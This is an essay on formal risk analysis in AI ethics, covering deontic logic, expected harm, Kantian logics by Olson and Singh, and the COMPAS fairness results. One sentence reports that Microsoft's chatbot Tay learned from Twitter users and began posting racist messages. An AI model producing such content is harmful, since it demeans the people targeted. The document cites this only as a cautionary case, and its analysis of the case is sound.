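# Strengths and limits of formal risk analysis in AI ethics: logic, probability and decision theory applied to value alignment

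## What formal risk analysis is and what it is asked to do in AI ethics

Formal risk analysis in AI ethics is the attempt to state ethical requirements and uncertain harms in logic, probability theory or decision theory. Turning a principle such as "do not put people in needless danger" into a formula is usually called formalisation. Because these languages have exact rules, anyone can then work out what follows from the formula, and a machine can apply it.

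Formal risk analysis in AI ethics combines symbolic logic, which philosophers have long used to test arguments, with the methods engineers have used since the 1970s to quantify the risk of accidents that have never happened. Both groups face a common problem in AI, because when a machine acts without a person approving each step, someone must decide in advance what it may do and how much danger it may create.

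### Three tools

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It usually takes one operator as basic, "it is obligatory that", and defines the others from it. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", where p is any statement. Then:

- p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory: F p = O(not p).
- p is permitted when its negation is not obligatory: P p = not O(not p).

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), you must return a friend's car by noon. Let p be "you return the car by noon". Then O p holds, and by the definitions it is forbidden not to return the car by noon. Buying the friend dinner as well is optional because it is neither obligatory nor forbidden.

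Definitions alone do not yield much, so the best-known system, Standard Deontic Logic, adds axioms. One of them rules out conflicts between obligations: if O p, then not O(not p). It rests on the idea that whatever is obligatory holds in every acceptable world, and that at least one acceptable world exists. If p and its negation were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that world, which is impossible. Someone who has promised the same car to two people for the same time may doubt this axiom, because it requires them to deny that one of the promises binds. The system also has the odd consequence that a duty to return the car implies a duty to return it or sell it, because returning it logically entails returning it or selling it. The encyclopedia entry describes each of the distinctively deontic principles as contestable, so choosing a deontic logic already means taking sides on some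 questions about duty.

Probability theory deals with uncertainty. Its most useful notion for ethical work is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another: Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B). Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test is positive for 99 per cent of sick people and 1 per cent of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, 100 are sick and 99 of those test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 999 test positive. A person who tests positive therefore has a 99 / 1,098 probability of being sick, or about 9 per cent. The share of the group that has the disease, here 0.1 per cent, is the base rate, and people who forget it become far too confident. Pettigrew (2020), in *Formal Methods*, uses the same percentages to expose a gap in a well-known argument for the existence of God.

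Decision theory adds values to the probabilities. It gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and then scores an act by its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an act with two outcomes:

EU = Pr(x₁) · u(x₁) + Pr(x₂) · u(x₂)

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut. It has a 0.9 probability of arriving early, which is worth 10, and a 0.1 probability of getting stuck and blocking a pavement, which is worth −20. The shortcut's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If the long route is certain to yield 6, the shortcut has the higher expected utility, though a risk-averse owner might still prefer the long route. If the probability of getting stuck rises to 0.2, the shortcut's expected utility falls to 4, below that of the long route.

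The usual defence of ranking acts this way appeals to the long run, as Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then about a hundred fewer people will die under the stricter law, because chance evens out over many accidents. The defence is weaker for a single choice. Compare a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills fifty people with a 1-in-10 chance of an event that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so the rule ranks the first as better, but nothing evens out if the choice comes up only once. Hansson allows that a policy can bundle such a choice with many others, but no bundle is large enough to even out a nuclear war.

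### Risk as expected harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common technical meanings of the word. A risk can be an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk for smokers) or the cause of one (smoking is a health risk). It can also be the probability of the event, as when a doctor puts a smoker's risk of a shortened life at about 50 per cent. Decision theorists speak of choice "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities, as with fair dice, and "under uncertainty" when the chooser does not, as with nearly all choices outside games of chance. In many technical disciplines, risk means expected harm, which is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity, often the number of deaths. Most formal work on AI uses this last meaning.

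Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is fairly recent. The encyclopedia traces this use to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the danger to the public from American nuclear power plants. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history published by the same regulator, describes how the study came about. A 1957 government report had described the consequences of a very bad reactor accident but could not give a realistic probability for one. A 1965 update made the consequences look worse, and the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, withheld it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the agency refused and committed to a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, which took three years, 60 people and about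 four million dollars.

Rasmussen's team defined risk as frequency times magnitude, or events per year times harm per event, and first applied the formula to cars. The United States had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 was fatal. That meant 50,000 deaths in a population of 200 million, so the average person's yearly chance of dying was about 1 in 4,000. Reactors were harder to assess because no commercial plant in the country had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. The team therefore divided a meltdown into sequences of smaller failures by pumps, valves and operators, estimated the rates of those failures, and combined the probabilities. They put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion.

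That figure later lost credibility. A review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis reported in 1978 that the methods were valuable, but that the team had underestimated its uncertainties and the executive summary claimed too much. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of that summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant. According to Bartel, the study had been the first to show that small coolant losses mattered much more than people had thought. The study's breakdown into failures was evidently more useful than its final figure.

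Multiplying probability by consequence leaves out relevant information even when the numbers are good. Rasmussen's team recognized some of these omissions. One accident a year that kills one person and one accident in 10,000 years that kills 10,000 carry the same risk, one death a year, although the public generally fears the single catastrophe more. Averages also hide who is in danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figure for fatal falls was 1 in 10,000 per year, but almost three out of four of the dead were 65 or older, so the figure overstated the risk for younger people and understated it for older people. The team also left it to society at large to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

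Hansson takes the point much further. A polluting factory may bring the whole country economic benefits that outweigh the total harm to health, while its neighbours bear all of the harm and receive little of the benefit. A calculation that adds everything up cannot represent their complaint. In another case, gas is leaking in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 0.9 chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so a manager who minimises expected harm sends the repairman in. That may be right, but a reasonable manager might refuse to do it to him, and the calculation has no term for that refusal or for whether the repairman volunteered.

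A defender of the product can reply that outcomes can be described more fully. "Ten people die" and "ten people die who never agreed to the danger" could then have different severities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this reply but considers it incomplete, since the wrong in exposing someone to danger is not part of any possible outcome and exists even if nobody gets hurt. Calculating expected harm separately for each person is also a partial fix, because it shows who bears the risk but not who consented to it.

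Under the standard test, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh it. Hansson would replace this with a rule that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary car traffic plausibly passes, because people who endanger one another on the roads also share the gains. The factory fails unless its neighbours get a fair share of some benefit. Hansson's test is closer to how most people think about danger, but it is less precise, because "fair" still needs a definition, whereas anyone with the inputs can compute the standard test.

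### Which values, and how to build them in

Value alignment means making an AI system act on the values it ought to act on. This involves the technical problem of getting a system to follow a given set of values, and the normative problem of which values it should follow and who decides. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis on machine learning, takes this division from the philosopher Iason Gabriel and describes the technical part as the mathematical formalising of values.

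Getting the delivery robot to choose the route with the higher expected utility is an easy technical task. Programming skill cannot settle the normative questions of whether a blocked pavement should have a utility of −20, and whether the robot's owner or the people on the pavement should set that number.

Reasonable people disagree about which considerations bear on a decision and how much weight each deserves, and so do ethical theories. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) concludes that developers should therefore be unsure what is right, and even whether a single right answer exists. A firm that builds in one set of values anyway needs a justification it can offer to people who would have chosen differently. The paper calls this a justificatory gap, and democratic control of alignment is one proposal for closing it. The gap extends beyond moral disagreement,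 because a system must also weigh non-moral reasons, on which people may agree even less.

### The case for formalising ethics, and the case against

Formal work catches mistakes that ordinary language hides. Thomas Aquinas argued that if everything is capable of not existing, then at some time nothing existed. On a natural reading, he moved from "for each thing there is a time when it does not exist" to "there is a time when no thing exists". Pettigrew uses the counting numbers to show that this step is invalid, since every number has a greater one but no number is greater than all the others. The same mistake is easy to make about machines. Even if every user of a chatbot has some setting that is safe for them, there may be no single setting that is safe for everyone. Pettigrew also cautions that an argument that fails in one logic may succeed in another, or may support its conclusion without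 guaranteeing it.

Theorem provers can do part of the checking. These programs test whether a statement follows from given statements, or whether the statements are consistent with one another. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote a proof of God's existence without noticing that its premises were inconsistent. His colleague Dana Scott repaired the proof, and decades later a program called Nitpick confirmed that Scott's version was consistent. A committee drafting a company's AI principles could also miss a contradiction. Sometimes no repair exists. An impossibility theorem proves that certain conditions, each attractive alone, cannot all hold together, and this is true of several popular fairness criteria for risk scores.

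Exact rules can also run as code. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a demonstration system that checks behaviour against explicit properties and settles conflicts between them by a declared order of priority, except for a few hard constraints that nothing may override. Exceptions to rules then follow from the order of priority without being written by hand, and an inspector can see why the system made them. According to the paper, however, such properties cannot determine which ethics a society should choose or compensate for a system's false beliefs about the world.

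Martin Peterson, a philosopher who studies engineering ethics at Texas A&M University, makes a more practical argument in the university's *The ethics of AI*. He argues that people cannot get AI to do what they want until they are clear about how to define value terms such as "bias", "fairness" and "safety", and that ambiguity in these words can lead to questionable results even with better training data. For a self-driving car, "safety" might mean the fewest deaths overall, the fewest deaths among people outside the car, or no single manoeuvre above a fixed level of danger. A car that does well by one of these definitions may do badly by another.

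Peterson's argument seems too strong as a claim about how to train a system. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) notes that machine ethics began with two strands, models built on a single ethical theory and models that picked up patterns from human decisions without an explicit theory. Today's chatbots descend more from the second strand, and they use the word "unfair" competently though nobody gave them a definition of it. The argument is much better as a claim about measurement. Peterson wants to build a scorecard that would show whether one AI system is better aligned than another, which requires deciding what counts toward the score. Tests of moral reasoning already have trouble with this. *Position* (2026) reports that each benchmark constructs its own dataset of moral norms, so two benchmarks may represent the same ethical theory differently. It is then hard to know what to conclude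 about a model that does well on one and badly on the other.

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that ethics can be formalised for AI, because it has no unified theory and so there is nothing consistent to formalise. Suppose a rescue robot can reach either a large group or a small one. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, sends it to the large group. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rights, may hold that each person deserves an equal chance of rescue whatever the size of the group. Any rule the programmer writes will favour one of these views. Translating the theories into symbols does not end the dispute. Spiegel pairs deontic logic with deontology, formalisms that trace the effects of actions with consequentialism, and logics of revisable default rules with virtue ethics, the theory that starts from good character.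 When combined, these formalisms can contradict one another just as the theories do. Spiegel calls them "not normatively neutral" and concludes that AI needs a new science of normativity.

Much of this objection is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that decision theory has traditionally favoured consequentialism, whose structure suits formal models, and the axiom against conflicting duties shows that logic is not neutral either. The link between default rules and virtue ethics is weaker, since a rule that allows exceptions can state a duty just as well. The objection's conclusion is also stronger than its premises support. A hospital can write down who gets the next free bed without a complete theory of ethics, and writing the rule down exactly is a good way for staff to discover that two of its clauses conflict. The objection does apply to anyone who presents such a formula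 as ethics itself and leaves the choice of theory unstated.

Three questions are therefore worth asking about any formal treatment of an ethical problem, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor study illustrates them. The first is whether the formula means the same as the principle. Frequency times magnitude measures expected harm but does not account for consent. The second is where the inputs come from. Rasmussen's team drew on failure records and engineering judgement, and the reviewers found the team too sure of its results. The third is which value judgement the formula assumes. In this case, it assumes that every death counts the same, regardless of who dies, who profits, or how many die at once.

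## Kant's universal law written as a logic

Immanuel Kant, the 18th-century German philosopher, held that people should act only on principles they could also will as a law for everyone. This is the Formula of the Universal Law, his first version of the categorical imperative, the basic rule of his ethics. It is a procedure for testing any principle a person might act on, not a list of forbidden acts, so it appeals to people who want a machine to judge cases its programmers never thought of.

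*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns the procedure into a formal system called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. Olson criticizes earlier work for giving machines lists of rules, such as "do not harm", that apply to acts regardless of their purpose. Under such a rule, a surgeon's incision counts as harm until someone writes an exception. Olson also criticizes this work for assuming that people can write down their moral intuitions in advance.

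### From a maxim to a law

Kant's term for a principle of action is a maxim. In Olson's logic a maxim has two parts, an action and the purpose it serves. Suppose Karli wants money to travel and considers promising her friend Jan to repay a loan, with no intention of repaying it. Her maxim is:

For(Karli makes Jan a false promise, Karli has travel money)

Two rules define acting on a maxim. The first is that the person performs the maxim's action and wills its purpose. The second is that the action is a cause of the purpose, which reflects Kant's idea that a rational person who wills an end also wills a means that works. Under further rules for willing, nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, and anyone who wills something also wills everything that follows from it.

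The next step replaces names with variables. "Every" applies to the variables for the agent and for anyone or anything named in the purpose, and "some" applies to those for anyone named only in the action. Karli's maxim becomes the law that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. If Jan's name stayed in, all these people would make their false promises to Jan under the law.

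The next step is to suppose that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows. Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. Olson adopts the practical reading of Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. On a rival reading, a maxim fails if the action would become impossible once everyone did it. This rules out false promises, which depend on a shared practice, but not murder, which would still be possible however many people did it.

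### The false promise

Nothing in these rules concerns promises or money, so Olson supplies three background facts:

1. Someone other than Karli also wills to have travel money.
2. A promise to repay brings in travel money only if the person who receives the promise believes it.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

Suppose Karli wills the universal law. Someone else wants travel money (the first fact), so under the law that person makes a false promise. Nobody then believes promises to repay (the third fact), so such promises no longer bring in travel money (the second fact), including Karli's promise to Jan. Since Karli wills whatever follows from what she wills, she wills that her promise is not a cause of her having the money. But she also wills her maxim, and so wills that her promise is a cause, which is a contradiction, so the maxim fails.

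None of the three facts is a moral claim, so Olson has derived a prohibition without telling the machine that lying is wrong. But the derivation depends mostly on the third fact, which is false, since people go on believing promises although some people break them. The third fact is also so strong that it makes the universal law unnecessary. Karli's maxim already involves a false promise that works. It can work only if Jan believes it, and Jan can believe it only if nobody makes false promises, yet Karli is making one. The contradiction therefore appears without imagining a world in which everybody does the same, the step that is central to Kant's test.

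Honest borrowing also becomes impermissible once we add the fact that somebody has made a false promise to repay. The logic then implies that nobody believes such promises, so an honest promise cannot bring in money either. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that a logic with only "every" and "some" cannot express this. The proposed remedy is to add "few" and "most". But if people believe promises as long as most are true, the verdict on Karli depends on how many others want travel money. If few do, trust may survive and her maxim may pass.

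### The murderer and the surgeon

In Olson's second case, the contradiction depends on the universal law. Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely. The case assumes that murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer, and that someone else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, everyone in that position murders the rival, so someone murders Karli, and killing Jan no longer gets Karli a secure job. This contradicts the causal claim in her maxim. It may seem strange that the proof depends on Karli's job security and never mentions Jan's life, but a Kantian would say that Karli's wrong is to make an exception of herself, which the proof does capture.

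Now suppose Karli is a surgeon who cuts into Jan, a willing patient, to save Jan's life. If everyone with this purpose did the same, cutting would still save lives, so no contradiction arises and the maxim passes. The same cut gets a different verdict because the purpose differs, as Olson intended, though Olson argues this case in prose without a formal proof. Jan's consent plays no part in the argument, because Olson's test, like a calculation of expected harm, has no term for consent. Forced surgery therefore passes too, since cutting into unwilling patients would also still save lives if everyone did it, unless someone adds a fact such as that patients would then avoid hospitals.

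In a third case Karli resolves never to help anyone, so as to have more leisure. Since everyone wants leisure, under the universal law nobody would help Karli. Nobody stays alive without help, so she would not be alive, yet only the living can will anything. Olson uses the difference between these contradictions to recover Kant's two kinds of duty. A maxim that defeats its own purpose gives a strict duty, such as never to make false promises, while one that defeats something all willing requires gives a looser duty, here to help some people sometimes. The derived formula oddly keeps the purpose of the rejected maxim, so Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure*.

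### What happens when nothing has been proved

A contradiction shows only that the machine cannot prove the maxim permissible. Olson turns this into a prohibition by adding a default rule that any maxim the machine cannot prove permissible is impermissible. Programmers call this negation as failure. Travellers use the same reasoning when they conclude that there is no 9:15 train because the timetable doesn't list one.

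The default gives little protection when the machine lacks relevant facts, because permission requires only that no contradiction follow from the facts supplied. A machine with no facts about promises finds no contradiction in Karli's maxim and permits it. The default does restrain a machine that has not finished reasoning. No general procedure can confirm that sentences in a logic this expressive will never yield a contradiction, so a machine that stops searching before it has proved there is none must refrain.

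Olson's rules also classify useless acts as wrong. Suppose Karli waters a plastic plant to make it grow. Her maxim requires watering to cause growth, but the facts rule that out, so watering is impermissible under the rules. Leaving the plant dry to make it grow is impermissible for the same reason. Since Olson defines an act as obligatory when omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible, Karli has both a duty to water the plant and a duty not to. A defender can reply that no rational person who knew the facts would adopt either maxim, but then the machine must filter out futile plans before applying the moral test.

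### Singh's version in a theorem prover

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) had already formalised the same principle, under the same practical reading, in the theorem prover Isabelle. Singh's maxims have three parts, a circumstance, an act and a goal, as in "When short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money." The principle prohibits any maxim that would be ineffective if everyone adopted it. Singh added it as an axiom to an existing deontic logic, then used Nitpick, the program that showed the axioms in Scott's version of Gödel's proof to be consistent, to confirm that the new axiom did not already follow from that logic and that adding it caused no inconsistency.

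Through working with the prover, Singh also discovered that the principle becomes inconsistent if it covers maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh therefore restricted it to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal.

Singh's main demonstration distinguishes lies from jokes. A lie, unlike a joke, achieves its goal only if someone believes it. Singh supplied a "convention of trust", the assumption that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. Singh then used Isabelle to prove that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, and that one may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim, a case that has long embarrassed Kantians. On the murderer case, Singh followed Korsgaard, who argues that such a murderer is himself a liar because he hides his intentions.

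The printed proofs do not match this account. The proof about lying uses neither the definition of a lie nor the convention of trust. The proof about joking does not use the convention either, and Singh notes that the murderer proof does not use Korsgaard's assumptions. The cause appears to be the definition of "well-formed". Singh meant that the circumstances do not logically include the act or the goal, but the printed formula means that, in every possible world, the circumstances hold, the agent does not perform the act, and the goal is not reached. Nobody ever acts on such a maxim, so the condition in "if everyone adopted it, it would be ineffective" is never met, and the statement is trivially true. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, whatever its content.

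Singh also ran eight tests of faithfulness to Kant. The new system passed all of them, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the plain deontic logic passed none. But two of the tests require only that the system *can* prohibit acts such as false promising and murder, and a system that prohibits too much passes those easily. Isabelle worked correctly throughout. It checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, but only a reader can notice that a definition does not mean what its author intended.

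### Duties that begin when another is broken

Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims because people could tailor the circumstances to get the verdict they want. Yet many duties hold only in certain circumstances, and some hold only after a person has done wrong, such as the duty to apologise for breaking a promise. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that Standard Deontic Logic cannot handle such duties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version in which you promise a friend on Monday that you will help her on Friday, and you will see her again on Saturday. Let k be "you keep your promise" and a be "you apologise".

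1. You ought to keep your promise: O k.
2. It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise: O(k → not a).
3. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise: not k → O a.
4. You do not keep it: not k.

All four lines could easily be true together. But by line 1 you keep your promise in every acceptable world, and by line 2 you do not apologise in any acceptable world where you keep it. You therefore do not apologise in any acceptable world, which gives O(not a). Lines 3 and 4 give O a. So you ought to apologise and you ought not to, which the axiom against conflicting duties rules out.

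Dropping that axiom does not help much, because it still follows that you ought to keep your promise *and* apologise for not keeping it. Another quick repair is to rewrite line 3 as O(not k → a). This removes the contradiction, but the new line adds nothing to line 1, which already implies it. Line 1 also implies that it ought to be that if you break your promise, you burn down your friend's house.

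Dyadic deontic logic, the kind Singh used, makes the condition part of the obligation. O(q | p) means that q is obligatory given p. On an early account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this holds when q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. In the promise example, keeping the promise and not apologising is best, breaking it and apologising is worse, and breaking it without apologising is worse still. Then O k holds, because you keep the promise in the best worlds overall, and O(a | not k) holds, because you apologise in the best worlds where you break it. This removes the contradiction, because breaking the promise no longer implies an unconditional duty to apologise.

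A conditional duty would be useless if it never became an actual duty, so logicians usually let it become one once its condition is settled. If you were supposed to help someone on Friday and didn't go, you ought to apologise once Friday has passed. Logicians then have to say what counts as settled. In José Carmo and Andrew Jones's family of logics, which Singh built on, a person's own decisions help to settle the condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that you could then replace your actual duty to help with a duty to apologise merely by deciding on Monday not to go.

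Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derived a further flaw in the newest version of Carmo and Jones's system and checked the derivation in the proof assistant Lean. In one example, a student's grade ought to be A given that it is A or B, and ought to be C given that it is C or D. In both situations, then, the grade ought to be "A or C". The axioms imply that the same holds when the grade is A, B, C or D, and therefore also when A is impossible and only B, C or D remains. "A or C" can then only mean C, so a student who cannot get an A ought to get a C, even though a B is available. A medical system that ranked treatments by such axioms could choose the third-best treatment over the second-best when the best was unavailable.

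Other logicians let one norm override another. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) encodes norms as constraints that a program may pre-empt, which also blocks Chisholm's contradiction. In approaches of this kind, it is hard to keep a broken duty distinct from a cancelled one. For example, if you break a promise to a friend, you owe an apology because the promise still bound you.

### Principles from ethics, facts from data

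Olson and Singh typed in their background facts by hand, but Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, would have a machine gather them. They oppose systems that learn values only by watching people, because how people behave does not settle how they ought to behave. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from Twitter users and was soon posting racist messages. They would take the principle from ethics and use observation only to establish the facts.

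The generalization principle resembles Kant's universal law. An agent's action plan consists of reasons and an act. The agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone with those reasons could act the same way while the reasons still held. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. The test proposition for his plan is that it is possible for everyone with these reasons to steal while he still gets away with it. If shops would respond with better security, the proposition is false and the theft is unethical. A machine could gather evidence by asking shop owners how they would react. Similarly, an ambulance may not use its siren on every trip merely to arrive sooner if drivers would learn to ignore sirens.

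This division of labour is clearer than Olson's, because anyone who doubts the verdict knows which factual claim to check. But the claim is hard to check because it concerns a world in which everybody steals, and a survey of shop owners gives only their guesses about it.

Kim and colleagues add a principle of maximising utility and a principle of respecting other people's autonomy. The second shows that such tests take little account of probability. If a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind, braking passes the autonomy test because the driver can rationally believe that a rear-end collision is avoidable, "even if this is improbable". Not braking fails the test, so the driver must brake. That may well be the right answer, but it would be the same whether the chance of a rear-end collision was 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

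### Describing the act

All three systems judge an act under a description that someone has to choose. Olson concedes that if Karli's maxim reads "destroy a collection of cells" instead of "murder Jan", the murder may come out permissible. This is because the cells appear only in the action, so the universalising step turns them into "some collection of cells". The resulting law is that everyone who wants a job over a rival destroys some cells somewhere, which a person can do by shaving. Adding the fact that these particular cells are Jan does not help, because the step works on the words of the maxim and drops the information about whose cells they are.

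A description can also be too narrow. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" can still be universalised, since few people have that name. Wording can also make an innocent act forbidden. "When I am a man, I will marry a man" seems to fail because, as critics of Kant point out, reproduction would stop if every man did this. Singh reports the usual Kantian answer, that the man's real maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone can adopt. That answer is convincing, but it depends on knowing what marriage is for, which the logic doesn't specify.

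The best guide comes from Kim and colleagues, who say that a plan should contain the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act. The watch thief's plan should mention an item in a shop, because he would have taken a ring just as readily. John Doe would lie under any other name, so his name does not belong in his maxim. Likewise, Karli would not be satisfied with destroying some other collection of cells, so her maxim has to mention Jan.

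This rules out many dishonest descriptions, but only for someone who knows the agent's reasons. In a rule-based machine, the reasons are whatever the programmer wrote down. A learned system may have no stated reasons, and a person or a second program must then put its behaviour into words. Singh suggests that machine learning might one day produce the maxims. The transparent proof would then depend on a learned judgement about what is morally relevant, although Singh chose a prover largely to avoid opaque moral judgements.

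### Can rules capture morality?

Moral particularists, the best known of whom is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, would expect this trouble. They hold that no set of principles captures what matters morally, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but it may not be if you find out that she stole it from a library.

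Formalists such as Kim and colleagues reply that particularists themselves accept that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based theory need not apply one rule to every case. Rules can include conditions, as action plans do. Particularists will answer that the list of conditions never ends, and that a programmer who adds "unless the lender stole the book" will soon find a case where that exception fails.

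A second reply appeals to duties that other duties can override. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you have promised to meet someone for lunch, but your child is choking and needs to go to hospital. The promise still counts, but the child's need outweighs it. Logics that allow for overriding can represent this without a complete list of exceptions. They fit the lunch case better than the case of the stolen book, where the particularist claims that there was no reason to outweigh in the first place.

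Olson's approach amounts to a third reply, since a procedure for testing maxims needs no list of duties. But the procedure needs a description of the act, and Olson grants that choosing one probably still takes moral intuition and judgement, as O'Neill and the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman have argued. The particularists seem to be right on that point, but their argument has much less force against a narrow system than against a machine that had to judge any maxim, whose designers could not list everything relevant. The designers of an ambulance's siren rule can list nearly everything that bears on it, such as the emergency, the traffic and the habits of other drivers, and they can revise the rule if they miss something.

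## The COMPAS risk score and the proofs that fairness criteria conflict

A siren rule is easy to revise as long as people agree on what counts as a failure. The critics and the developer of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, did not agree. They looked at the same defendants in the same county, but the critics concluded that the program was biased against Black people and the developer concluded that it was fair. Researchers soon proved that both sides could be right about the figures, because no imperfect program can meet both sides' standards of fairness when two groups reoffend at different rates.

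### What COMPAS predicts and what ProPublica found

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The dispute began in 2016 with an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Most people who enter the jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into several scores. The disputed score predicts whether a person will commit a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. Northpointe, the developer, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

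The scores are calculated from answers to 137 questions, some taken from criminal records. ProPublica reported that Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret. Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Elsewhere, according to ProPublica, judges also used them to decide who could enter drug treatment instead of the usual process and who should get a long or a lenient sentence.

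ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and searched court and jail records for new arrests. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and compared the predictions with the arrest records of 7,214 people over two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate: share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
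| False-negative rate: share of reoffenders whom COMPAS missed | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's charge of bias rests on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated medium or high risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to be rated low risk.

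Northpointe replied by citing the last row, where about six in ten flagged people in each group reoffended, so a flag meant nearly the same thing for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this standard predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica checked every score from 1 to 10 and found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often. This is most of what calibration within groups requires. The full condition also requires each score to equal the reoffending rate among the people who receive it, which scores from 1 to 10 are not meant to do.

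Calibration matters to a judge. If a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent chance of reoffending for one group and 40 per cent for another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. COMPAS had this fault with men and women. Among people with a high score, 61 per cent of men reoffended, compared with 48 per cent of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

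ProPublica and Northpointe looked at the same people, but ProPublica counted how many of those who did not reoffend had been flagged, while Northpointe counted how many of those who had been flagged reoffended. As with the disease test described earlier, the two counts can give very different impressions.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the four rows of the table depend on one another. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. Write FNR for the false-negative rate. The rule then flags (1 − FNR) × pN reoffenders. Write PPV for the precision (the usual abbreviation, for "positive predictive value"). For every flagged reoffender there are (1 − PPV) / PPV flagged people who do not reoffend. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

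FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. In both groups, 60 per cent of flagged people reoffend and the rule misses 40 per cent of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged reoffenders (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged people (60% reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
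| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The rule has the same precision and miss rate in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. The formula has no term for race or for how the rule works. If precision is equal across groups and base rates differ, the false-positive and false-negative rates cannot both be equal across groups.

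The proof accounts for only part of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, the county's base rates would have made the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. The proof shows that some imbalance is unavoidable, but it does not determine how large the imbalance must be or which error rate it must affect.

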